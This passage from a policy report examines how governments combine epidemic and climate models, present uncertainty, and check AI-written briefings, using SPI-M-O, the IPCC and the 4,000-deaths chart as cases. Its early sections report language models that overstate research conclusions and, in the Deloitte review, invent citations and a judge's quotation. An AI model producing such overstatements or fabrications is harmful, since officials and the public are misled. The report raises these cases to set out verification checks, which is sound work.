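Officials have also begun to use language models to write the advice itself. In 2025 the UK government's Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and the government reported that the results nearly matched those officials had reached by hand. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

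In early 2024, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, had a language model and its own staff summarise the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. That model is now very old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a blind comparison on a department's own documents is still a good way to check AI-written summaries.

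Overstatement is harder to notice than bad writing. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to draw a broader conclusion than the research supported, such as by turning "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. Newer models may do better, but a department should measure that before relying on it.

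Report 9 estimated 510,000 deaths if no measures were taken and people did not change their behaviour. A summary stating that the virus "would kill 510,000 people" leaves out those assumptions, so a minister could mistake the estimate for a prediction of what will happen. A checker who looks only for the figure in the source will find it and approve the sentence.

Invented sources are easier to catch, but only if somebody checks them. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a review of automated penalties for jobseekers, after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a judge in a Robodebt case. The department had published it before anyone noticed these errors. Deloitte had used a language model and disclosed this only in the corrected version.

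The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes, but they still make some on easy tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a group.

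An official who tries a tool on a few questions sees roughly how often its individual answers are right, but a department that uses it every day depends on many answers all being right. Suppose a briefing contains 40 factual statements and each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97^40, or about 30%. If each statement has a 99.9% chance of being right, that rises to 96%.

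Real briefings should do better than the 97% calculation suggests. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures. Models have also made significant progress on the test in six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Errors with pictures are still a particular worry for climate and epidemic briefings, because much of the evidence is in charts. Officials should give the model the numbers behind a chart rather than an image of it.

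### Checks to require

A department that uses a learned model or an AI-written briefing should be able to show that it has done the following:

- Held out unusual periods. For an epidemic model, the developers should leave out the whole wave in which a new variant took over, and not a random tenth of all weeks, which would let the program learn from the week before and the week after. For a climate model they should leave out the warmest years and run the warm-ocean test.
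- Run a mechanistic model beside it. If the two disagree, the analysts should find out why before anyone averages them. If they agree, the analysts should check that the learned model did not train on the other's output, in which case agreement means little.
- Written down when not to use it. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) includes this in a checklist for developers. A department could turn it into an alarm that warns users when, say, the share of a new variant passes a set level.
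- Traced every claim to its source. The checker opens the source and compares the wording, including the conditions attached to a number. At three minutes each, 40 claims take two hours, which may be most of the time that the AI saved.
- Checked in the other direction for omissions. Tracing claims cannot reveal what a summary leaves out. Somebody who knows the subject should list the main findings and caveats in the sources before reading the summary, because automation bias makes it hard to miss something that a fluent text doesn't mention.
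- Recorded the use of AI in the advice itself. The note should identify the model and version, which parts it wrote, and which documents it received.
- Named the person who checked it, and what that person checked. "Reviewed by officials" tells a minister nothing. "J. Smith compared every figure in sections 2 and 4 with its source on 3 October" can be tested later.

A second language model can help trace claims by finding the passage that should support each one. But it may miss the same errors as the first model, so the named person should still read the passages behind any claim that could change the decision.

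### What faster models are worth

Faster models mainly help a minister compare more options. Suppose a government wants to compare ten emissions paths over 75 years, with 50 simulations of each to separate the effect of policy from natural variation. This requires 37,500 simulated years. Clark and colleagues' emulator simulates about 775 years a day on one chip, so 50 chips would finish in a day. At a hundredth of the speed, the same work would take more than three months, and the minister would probably see two or three paths instead of ten.

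Beucler and colleagues find that AI models gain much of their speed by taking longer time steps and tracking only the variables their users want. A minister therefore can't use them to examine something the developers left out, such as air pollution. Running more simulations also doesn't correct an error they all share. If an emulator understates the response to carbon dioxide by a fifth, the average of 500 runs will also understate it by a fifth, and the narrow range of results could give false reassurance.

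Analysts can therefore sensibly use an emulator to narrow the choice. Ten measures, each either used or not, make 1,024 possible packages, and a detailed epidemic model may be too slow to compare them all. Analysts could run 100 packages in the detailed model, train an emulator on the results and use it to rank the rest. Before the minister sees the leading packages, they should run them in the detailed model, along with a few that the emulator ranked low, to check whether it wrongly discarded a good option.

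## Combining many models into one piece of advice

Governments usually have several models of the same problem, built by different teams, and the models disagree. A minister cannot act on ten estimates at once, so someone has to combine them or choose between them. SPI-M-O, the UK's committee of epidemic modellers, did this every week during the COVID-19 pandemic. The IPCC does it for climate research over several years, with governments taking part.

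### How SPI-M-O combined its models

In the first months of the pandemic, the modellers compared their estimates and agreed a range by discussion. From about May 2020 they used a statistical method for some of their work. The *Modelling* chapter of the advice for future chief medical and scientific advisers describes how they treated each kind of result:

- Estimates of the present, such as R (the average number of people each case infects). The committee merged results from at least three models, and often more than ten.
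- Projections a few weeks ahead, and scenarios in which R changed to a stated value on a stated date. It merged these too.
- Scenarios covering many weeks or months. It compared these without merging them, and looked for lessons in the differences.

Averaging makes sense for R on a given date, because every model estimates the same quantity. Long-range scenarios rest on different assumptions about vaccines and behaviour, so their average would not match any of the sets of assumptions used. McLean (2023), who co-chaired SPI-M-O from late March 2020, gives an example from that spring, when the government was considering relaxing social distancing. The committee put graphs from four university groups on one page and explained where they agreed and differed.

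To combine estimates of R, the modellers gave every model the same weight. Statisticians more often give extra weight to estimates with narrow ranges. *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)* (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) explains that this would have been a mistake here, because a model's range can be narrow when it leaves out some sources of uncertainty. In the paper's example of 11 models for one part of the UK, one model estimated R at between 0.79 and 0.80, and another at between 0.44 and 1.14. Under the usual weighting, the combined uncertainty range would have depended largely on the first model and one other with a narrow range.

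With equal weights, the combined estimate is the plain average of the *k* central estimates, and its 90% range is

average ± 1.645 × √[Σ(*σ*ᵢ² + *τ*²)] / *k*.

Here *σ*ᵢ is the uncertainty reported with model *i*'s estimate, and *τ* measures how much the models' estimates differ beyond what those uncertainties explain. The committee then rounded the range to one decimal place, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up, so that rounding could only widen it.

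According to *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024), the modellers left a model out only if its output contained a clear error or behaved in a way that had no epidemiological justification. They could not drop models for a poor record, because nobody can observe R directly and score the estimates against it. Climate scientists can compare models with measured temperatures, which allowed the IPCC to give less weight to models that overestimate warming.

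Even a wide combined range can be useful. In autumn 2020, five SPI-M-O models together estimated between 13,000 and 49,000 new infections a day in England, according to a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The government's "reasonable worst case" for planning had assumed 12,000 to 13,000. Ministers did not need a more precise figure to see that the epidemic had exceeded the scenario the government had planned for.

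### What the average hides

A combined range is less useful when the models disagree about whether the epidemic is growing, that is, whether R is above 1. Suppose three models report the following:

| Model | Data it uses | 90% range for R | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital admissions | 0.80–0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | Deaths | 0.83–0.93 | 0.88 |
| C | Positive tests | 1.07–1.17 | 1.12 |
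| Combined | | 0.81–1.09, published as 0.8–1.1 | 0.95 |

A minister who sees "0.8 to 1.1" will probably conclude that the epidemic is roughly flat and may be shrinking slowly. None of the models supports that reading, since the midpoint, 0.95, lies outside all three of their ranges. If each round of infection takes five days, new infections fall by about a quarter in 30 days at an R of 0.95, but nearly double at model C's central estimate.

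Adding models can hide an outlier from the combined range. Suppose nine models have a central estimate of 0.86, model C still has 1.12, and all ten have ranges as wide as those in the table. The combined range is then 0.84 to 0.93, which the committee would publish as 0.8 to 1.0. Model C's results still indicate just as strongly that infections are rising, but the published range doesn't go above 1. The formula gives the uncertainty in the models' average, which shrinks as models are added, rather than the spread among the models. In Maishman and colleagues' example, three of the 11 models had ranges extending above 1, the highest to 1.16, but the combined range went no higher than 0.86.

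Something close to the three-model example happened in September 2021, after the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) had taken over the weekly estimates using the same method. Its *Epidemiology Modelling Review Group (EMRG) consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021), dated 29 September, put R in England between 0.8 and 1.1. Manley and colleagues later separated the models by the data they used. Those fitted only to cases gave a combined range of 0.98 to 1.15, and those fitted only to hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93. Two versions of one London model, one using cases and the other admissions, also gave very different estimates, so the data must explain much of the disagreement.

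Schools had just reopened, and because children seldom need hospital care, infections spreading among pupils would have shown up in tests but hardly at all in admissions. If that was why the estimates differed, ministers needed to know that infections were rising among the young but had not yet reached people likely to fall seriously ill. They could not have learned this from a range of 0.8 to 1.1.

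UKHSA warned that its range included values above and below 1, and it published charts with a separate bar for each model. But the text of the statement did not mention that the models' estimates differed depending on which data they used. The official methodology, *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate*, uses almost exactly this situation as an example of what the modellers should discuss when they write the commentary.

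Later estimates supported the models that used cases. The Office for National Statistics' random testing survey, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2021), estimated that about 786,300 people in England would have tested positive in the week to 2 October, up from 658,800 the week before. UKHSA raised its range for R to 0.9–1.1 on 6 October and to 1.0–1.2 by 20 October. This comparison is an imperfect test of the models, because the estimates of 29 September described transmission about two weeks earlier.

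Manley and colleagues found that weighting each type of data equally, instead of each model, hardly changed the combined range, so better weights would not have solved the problem. Adding one sentence would have helped a lot: "Models that use positive tests suggest growth, and models that use hospital data suggest decline."

### The dispute over consensus

SPI-M-O's estimates went into a written consensus statement, and SAGE, the wider scientific advisory group, then wrote its minutes in the same form. The practice goes back to Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

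Agreeing on a text caused little delay. McLean received the groups' papers by Tuesday evening, the committee met on Wednesday, and the statement was ready by six on Thursday morning, in time for that day's SAGE meeting. She puts the delay at no more than a day and a half, while her co-chair, Graham Medley, put it at no more than two days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Scientific and technical advice*, a chapter of its report on political decision-making, accepts Medley's figure and concludes that the delay was worthwhile.

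The more serious complaint is that the agreed text left out dissenting views. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views. He thought that presenting a single view gave policymakers too few options and so steered them towards one course. The inquiry found that the minutes did exclude dissenting opinions that could have been significant, and that readers could assume everyone present had agreed with the text.

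Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who received a range of expert opinions would ask which expert to listen to. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of one that many people had tested. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022) adds that consensus kept any one modeller's policy preferences from controlling the advice, because members of the committee, whose motto became "Tell me why I'm wrong", had to defend their assumptions to rivals.

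Consensus advice sometimes stated how confident the scientists were. GO-Science, the government office that supported SAGE, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O's members questioned any group whose result stood out. Often the group had used different data or assumptions. If the result still looked sound, the committee was supposed to express lower confidence in the agreed estimate. SAGE's minutes of 17 September 2020 record high confidence that infections were rising, and moderate confidence that R was above the official estimate, because the data did not yet reflect the reopening of schools.

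The inquiry found that SAGE used confidence ratings only occasionally. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, said it should have used them more thoroughly from the beginning. He also pointed out that he and Patrick Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that officials could watch SAGE's debates. The inquiry observed that spoken briefings helped only those who were in the room or saw a record of them, and it is unclear whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

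The inquiry judged that consensus had worked on balance, and that recording every differing opinion would have taken far too long in a crisis. It recommended that future minutes state the group's level of confidence, highlight uncertainties and explain their causes. Hallett also wants advisers to offer a range of options.

Van-Tam's argument is a good objection to sending a prime minister ten competing papers, but a much weaker one to adding two lines to an agreed paper to record a serious disagreement and what evidence would settle it. The advisory groups in Scotland and Wales did something similar by stating in their written advice when members had not reached a consensus.

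Estimates of the doubling time in March 2020 show how those lines might have helped. On 20 March, when SAGE's consensus was still five or six days, the modellers saw analyses from Manchester and Public Health England that both put it at about three. Pellis and colleagues, who did the Manchester work, recall that the best-known modelling groups and journals had dominated the discussion until then. Ministers would have learned that waiting might be far more dangerous than they thought if they had received a note reading "two groups find three days, and this week's case counts will show who is right". But the note would have come only three days before the lockdown, so it could not have saved much time. Inviting dissent weeks earlier would have helped more, when less prominent groups had estimates that few people were discussing.

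### How the IPCC agrees on a text

The IPCC has 195 member governments and three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. For each major report, a working group follows roughly these steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau of elected scientists chooses the authors. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234.
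2. The authors assess the published research and write a draft, which other experts review.
3. They revise it, and both experts and governments comment on the second draft. Review editors check that the authors have considered every comment. The 2021 report received about 78,000.
4. The authors write a short summary for policymakers, and governments send comments on it.
5. Government delegates meet, often for a week or two, and go through the summary line by line. They have to agree on each sentence, and the authors attend to make sure that it remains consistent with the full report.

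Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its wording. They negotiate line by line only the summary, the part most officials and journalists read.

The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It may estimate how quickly emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C, and what that might cost, but it does not recommend 2°C as the limit or tell a country how much to cut. This is close to Jonathan Birch's idea of "normatively light" advice and has the same weakness, because the IPCC still has to choose which emissions paths to discuss.

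IPCC authors express probability in fixed phrases. The IPCC's guidance for its 2007 report set out a scale of these phrases, and the report added others, such as "more likely than not" for a probability over 50%.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
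| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The categories overlap, so something that is virtually certain is also likely. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, by how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

Official advisers do not all use the same scale to define words such as "likely". UKHSA's epidemic statements followed a scale from the intelligence services, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. A minister who read advice based on different scales in the same week could see the word used with two meanings.

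### What readers make of "very likely"

The scale works only if readers understand the words as intended, and experiments suggest that most do not. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the report's authors meant, with a lowest and a highest value.

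One group saw only the sentences, and 3% of its members gave a range for "very likely" that, averaged over three sentences, lay entirely above 90%. A second group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, but only 6% of its members gave such a range. The test was strict, since a reader whose lowest values averaged even slightly below 90% did not pass. Some of the sentences with negative words were confusing because the researchers had reversed them to get enough examples, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes… will not continue". But "very likely" appeared in the IPCC's own sentences, so the reversals do not explain its poor results.

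Budescu and other colleagues then ran a much larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the great majority read "very likely" as around 70%. That leaves about a 30% chance of the event not happening, at least three times the chance the IPCC intended. Budescu warned in an interview with Verma, Howgego and Padma that this dilutes the IPCC's message.

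Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms more accurately when the numbers were printed in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, compares this format with giving readers a separate table of definitions. The share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definition rose from about 19% to 37% for "very likely", and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". The numbers also reduced differences in interpretation between languages. But most estimates for "very likely" still didn't match the definition, even when it was printed in the sentence.

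Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues set new boundaries using American readers' answers, then tested them on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This remedy is less convincing because it counts more answers as correct without telling readers any more about the climate. If "very likely" came to include 75%, more people would interpret it correctly, but an author who meant 95% would need another way to say so.

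His other proposals are better. The IPCC would always print a numerical range beside the word, and authors with good evidence could give a narrower one, such as "likely (65% to 75%)". These studies tested members of the public, and ministers may do better or worse. But adding a number takes almost no effort, so an adviser has little reason to wait for a study of ministers.

### Whether governments should approve the advice

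| | SPI-M-O | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A statement the morning after the meeting | Several years for a full assessment |
| Government influence | Officials asked most of the questions and did most of the drafting | Governments nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary |
| Room for dissent | Lively in meetings, but often missing from the text that ministers read | Rules call for reports to reflect differing scientific views, and governments can have objections recorded |

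The IPCC's procedure would be too slow for an epidemic that doubles every three days. But it protects dissent better, because authors must respond to written objections and the IPCC later publishes the comments. SPI-M-O could do some of this with little effort by keeping a list of its members' objections and the committee's answers.

SPI-M-O was not fully separate from government, although its members were described as "independent academics". Medley writes that members supplied the scientific content, but that civil servants largely wrote the statements, for other civil servants. McLean was chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence while she co-chaired SPI-M-O. After UKHSA took over the estimates of R, its chief executive had to approve them, and would advise whether to release any he or she had not approved.

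Government approval strengthens accountability because a parliament or court can then treat the summary as something the government knew and agreed to. A minister whose delegation accepted, sentence by sentence, that human activity is warming the planet cannot plausibly claim later that nobody explained it. SAGE papers don't have that status, because a minister can always reply that the advice was the scientists' own.

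The drawback of requiring governments' approval is that they can keep material out of the summary. In 2014, for example, the draft summary on limiting emissions included charts that grouped countries by income. Governments removed them because the grouping might have affected negotiations over who should cut most, though the data stayed in the full report. A government that blocks a sentence can cite the approved summary as the agreed science, and few voters will learn what it blocked. Journalists cannot attend the meetings, but a specialist bulletin publishes accounts that often name the countries involved.

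On balance, approval by many governments helps, because the authors can resist wording that contradicts their report and the governments want different things. If an oil exporter and a small island state both accept a sentence, it is hard to dismiss as propaganda for either. This argument does not support approval by a single government, because when the head of one agency can hold back an estimate of R, nobody with an opposing interest is there to object. A national government that wants to approve its scientists' text should therefore publish their version beside its own and name the official who made each change. The IPCC could likewise record which government asked for each deletion from its summaries.

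## Briefing decision-makers and checking that they understand

A minister can approve every sentence of a summary without understanding it. In 2020 Boris Johnson had the authority to impose a lockdown on England, several alternatives to choose from, a parliament to answer to, and briefings from the country's most senior scientific and medical advisers. The private notes of one adviser, Patrick Vallance, suggest that Johnson often did not understand what they told him.

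### Authority without understanding

Vallance wrote notes almost every evening, and Hallett quotes several in her report for the Covid-19 inquiry. In May 2020 he described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools. Ten days later he wrote that Johnson could remember the difference between types of test for only one session. In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". On 22 July, four months after the first lockdown began, he wrote that Johnson could not grasp doubling times.

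A minister who misunderstands doubling times may wait too long to act. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, gave MPs an example on 3 November 2020, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). England had just over 2,500 COVID-19 patients in hospital at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 by the day he spoke. Someone who assumes that the number will rise by another 7,500 would expect about 17,500 patients a month later, but there will be about 40,000 if it quadruples again.

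Confusing relative with absolute risk can hide who benefits from a policy. Suppose a rule halves everybody's risk of dying. It saves five lives among a million people who each face a 1 in 100,000 risk, and 25,000 among a million who each face a 1 in 20 risk.

Vallance wrote the notes to vent while under great stress, and they give only his side. He told the inquiry that Johnson's difficulty was not necessarily unique. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, testified that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material, and the inquiry heard that civil servants without scientific training struggled too. Matt Keeling, one of the modellers, said that politicians often asked questions no model could answer, and that modellers found it hard to explain the uncertainties clearly.

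Ministers in Northern Ireland had less information, and did not receive the minutes of the group that advised their health department on the science. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, told the inquiry she was still unsure how much her advisers had interpreted SAGE's work themselves and how much they had relied on the views of their UK counterparts. But Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked for SAGE's papers, and ministers who never ask about the basis for advice are partly responsible for not knowing it.

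### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

Hallett found that ministers did not understand the difference between a forecast and a scenario. The best-known example is a chart the government used in autumn 2020 to justify England's second lockdown.

The chart came from work on a "reasonable worst case", the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. Officials use such scenarios to plan, for example, how many hospital beds to prepare. Edmunds (2023) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds* that the Cabinet Office had specified the previous scenario in July as a series of arbitrary doublings that anyone could have worked out on a spreadsheet. The epidemic began to exceed that scenario in September, so SPI-M-O started on a replacement. Four modelling groups produced drafts between 9 and 19 October.

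SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) sets out what the drafts assumed:

- R started between 1.3 and 1.5, roughly its level in late September and early October.
- Extra contact between people in winter raised transmission by about 10%.
- The government added no restrictions to those of early October. The drafts therefore left out the regional "tiers" that it introduced in the middle of the month.
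- Nobody could catch the virus twice, so each wave peaked when the virus began to run out of people to infect.

The most pessimistic draft, from the University of Cambridge and Public Health England, showed deaths in England peaking at about 4,000 a day. SPI-M-O summarised the four drafts as showing a large epidemic that peaked in December at about 2,000 deaths a day. It warned that the timing and size of the peak were very sensitive to the assumptions.

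If each round of infection takes five days and we ignore immunity, an R of 1.5 produces about one and a half times as many new infections as an R of 1.3 after 15 days, and more than five times as many after 60 days.

On 31 October Vallance showed all four curves at a Downing Street press conference. Johnson then announced the lockdown and said that no responsible prime minister could ignore "the message of those figures", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020).

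Critics soon noticed that the scenarios were three weeks old. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* pointed out that, under the scenario that reached 4,000 deaths a day, England should already have had about 1,000 a day. The UK government's *Prime Minister's Briefing 30th October 2020* (2020), a page of data prepared the day before the press conference, gave 280 for the whole UK. Anyone who compared the two documents could have seen that the highest curve was already far too high.

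Newspapers and some politicians then attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. In the House of Lords, Lord Rooker complained that the press conference had given no sources and that only the small print revealed the early October date (Hansard, *Covid-19*, 2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation also objected. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* notes that the government published the sources for the slides three days late and had not openly shared the data and assumptions behind the worst case. Osborne (2020) reported in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* that Vallance expressed regret if his handling of the data had caused public concern.

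The critics were right that the top curve was out of date and that the public could not see its assumptions, but they were wrong to call it a failed prediction. The modellers had drawn it as an upper limit for planning, based on a scenario that had stopped applying when the government introduced the tiers. England's lockdown began on 5 November, so nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

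The government also had much better evidence for a lockdown. Every week SPI-M-O combined its models into a six-week projection and compared earlier projections with what had happened. Vallance told the MPs that, if nothing changed, the latest projection showed hospital admissions passing their spring peak towards the end of November and deaths possibly matching their spring peak in mid-December. Short projections are more reliable partly because the people who will soon fall ill have already caught the virus. James Naismith of Oxford made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street*, adding that even the most optimistic models agreed on about 500 deaths a day within two to three weeks. Whitty told the MPs that he based much of his own advice on the number of patients already in hospital, not on long-range modelling.

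The decision to lock down was therefore easier to defend than the chart. Edmunds calls using the chart "clearly a mistake", which damaged the reputation of the modellers, modelling and the government.

### What the label should have said

The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) warn in capital letters that the chart's curves are scenarios, not predictions or forecasts, and Vallance said aloud that they were scenarios. But the warning did not explain what the scenarios represented. The chart's title was also misleading. It described daily deaths "if no changes in policy or behaviour", but policy had changed two weeks earlier.

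Officials would probably have dropped the chart if they had had to write a better label for it. That label would have read: "This chart shows four draft planning scenarios made between 9 and 19 October. They assume that R starts between 1.3 and 1.5 and that winter raises transmission by about 10%, and they leave out the regional tiers. Together they suggest a peak of about 2,000 deaths a day in December. One reaches 4,000, but it already overstates deaths. The next chart is a better guide to the next six weeks."

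Four days later the government showed the scenarios again, with a more modest message that the four drafts could support. Its new slides said that deaths could exceed April's peak if it did not act, and that the curves all showed "a general trend" (UK government, 2020).

Even with a perfect label, the chart would have shown only what might happen if the government did nothing more, while ministers were choosing between acting at once and waiting. SPI-M-O's *Medium Term Projections* (2020), based on trends to 26 October, matched that choice much more closely. It plotted deaths on the current trend beside two scenarios, one in which R fell to 0.6 on 2 November and one in which it fell a week later. The public could have seen from that chart how many deaths a lockdown might prevent and how many more might follow from a week's delay.

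### How climate negotiators used forecasts

Decision-makers may also give little weight to a clearly presented forecast. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested this on 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). Over half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The researchers interviewed each person face to face:

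1. The policymaker estimated how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C by 2100, given the pledges countries had made.
2. The researchers described a specific path for emissions, which stayed roughly constant after 2030, and showed what 30 climate models projected for it.
3. The policymaker gave new probabilities for the same four ranges, taking that path as given.

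About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four estimates. On a scale where zero means a perfect match, their average distance from the forecast fell from 0.41 for the first estimates to 0.32 for the second, a reduction of only about a fifth.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three charts. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the average. The second chart added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move their estimates close to the forecast, except for warming above 4°C. The type of chart made no difference to a group of MBA students who took the same test while preparing for a simulated negotiation. A government should test its charts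 on ministers and officials, because students may react differently.

Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons why the policymakers held on to their first estimates. They were more confident in those estimates than the students were. Negotiators, who stayed further from the forecast than the other policymakers, may have hesitated to move away from their country's position. Some people may also have answered the easier question of how much warming they expected, factoring in their own doubts about the emissions path. If so, they treated a scenario as a forecast, as many viewers of the 4,000-deaths chart did.

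The researchers consider it rational for anyone without special knowledge to adopt the models' forecast. That is a little too strong, because 30 models can share an error, and the IPCC has since stopped relying so heavily on their spread. But such doubts would justify wider estimates, not estimates that stayed close to each person's prior belief.

Only 18% of the policymakers gave initial probability estimates that added up to 100%, and the students did no better. Advisers should not assume that a minister who seems to follow a probability has understood it.

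### A briefing procedure

These findings suggest a procedure that would take perhaps half an hour for a major decision. It applies whether officials or an AI system drafted the briefing.

1. Hand over one page of assumptions. It gives the date of the data, the few assumptions that matter most, who chose each one, and anything that has changed since. In October 2020 the missing tiers belonged on its first line.
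2. Explain what would change the result. For each main assumption, the adviser says how wrong it would have to be to reverse the advice, and when new data will settle the matter.
3. Ask what the decision-maker expects before showing the result, and then discuss the difference. Everyone in Paris gave a first estimate, so the experiment cannot show whether stating it made people cling to it. The adviser should treat the answer as a starting point and keep it out of the minutes.
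4. Show the range before any single number, with a dot for each model and a figure beside words such as "likely". People who hear "4,000" first may remember nothing else.
5. Put the options side by side, including waiting.
6. Ask the decision-maker to explain the result in their own words.
7. Write down the answers and file them with the decision, where a parliament or court can later find them. Repeat one or two of the questions the next day.

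The last step deals with the problem Vallance noticed, that decision-makers can forget an explanation by the next meeting. Tom Irving, who helped run SPI-M-O's secretariat, lists nine lessons in *Challenges In Communicating SAGE's Covid Modelling* (2023), and "Repeat yourself often" appears twice.

For the October chart, the questions might have gone like this:

| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Answer that calls for another explanation |
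|---|---|---|
| What does the top curve show? | "The worst of four drafts, if we had added nothing since early October." | "What the scientists expect by Christmas." |
| What has changed since the modellers drew it? | "We brought in the tiers, and deaths are well below the curve." | "Nothing, these are the latest figures." |
| Admissions double every 17 days. What if we wait 17 days? | "We start with twice as many a day, and they keep rising for a while after we act." | "We lose two and a half weeks." |
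| What would persuade you not to do this? | "Admissions of older people levelling off." | "Nothing, the model is clear." |

A prime minister may resent being tested by an adviser. The adviser can instead ask how the prime minister will explain the chart to the cabinet or the public. This is just as informative, and more tactful because the government has to prepare that explanation anyway. A minister could rehearse the answers, so the adviser should change a number and ask again. If the answers are still wrong and the decision cannot wait, the adviser should record this and make sure that other ministers hear the same briefing before the cabinet decides.

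The questions test whether the minister understands the evidence, not whether he or she agrees with the advice. A minister who can explain the six-week projection correctly may still decide that a lockdown would do more harm than good.

Advisers also have to resist pressure to simplify too much. Andrew Morris, who chaired Scotland's advisory group, told the inquiry that governments often prefer a single best prediction. A minister given only that prediction cannot tell likely outcomes from remote ones.

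### Training ministers before the next emergency

Hallett wants the UK government and the devolved administrations to prepare a short training module on the main scientific and modelling concepts, which decision-makers and officials would take at the start of an emergency. She rightly includes communications staff, because most of the harm from the 4,000-deaths chart came after it reached the public.

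The timing is the weakest part of the proposal. In early March 2020, infections were doubling about every three days, and ministers had little time for lessons. A minister who learns about doubling times in the first week of an epidemic may learn too late to use that knowledge.

Experience in 2020 suggests that one session would not be enough. SPI-M-O wrote plain guides to its concepts, and modellers ran "teach-ins". John Edmunds held one on 1 June 2020, at a time chosen so that the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, could attend. Edmunds believes that Sunak did, but cannot confirm it because the session was on Zoom, so he does not know whether Sunak understood the material either. Despite the guides and teach-ins, the government presented the chart five months later.

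Edmunds gives more credit to people who worked alongside the decision-makers. He thinks understanding improved after Rob Harrison joined the Cabinet Office in late 2020 and modellers went there on secondment. From January 2021 SPI-M-O's co-chair, Angela McLean, often attended meetings of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce to answer questions. Nobody measured how much difference this made, but a colleague in the room can answer a minister's questions about a new chart that a course taken months earlier could not have covered.

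The UK Government replied to Hallett in March 2026 without mentioning the module. She had proposed it in the body of her report, not among the 19 formal recommendations that the reply was written to answer. The government passed her other findings to its policy teams "for consideration". It promised to use a dashboard to track the commitments in its reply, but the module is not one of them, so it could be dropped without anyone deciding to reject it.

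The government's pandemic exercises are a better setting for such training. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever, and it has promised to report the lessons in winter 2026. In the next exercise, officials could give ministers an out-of-date worst-case chart and ask them to announce a decision based on it. Officials could then publish how many ministers asked for the chart's date and assumptions before announcing their decision.

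## Deciding, giving reasons and overriding a model

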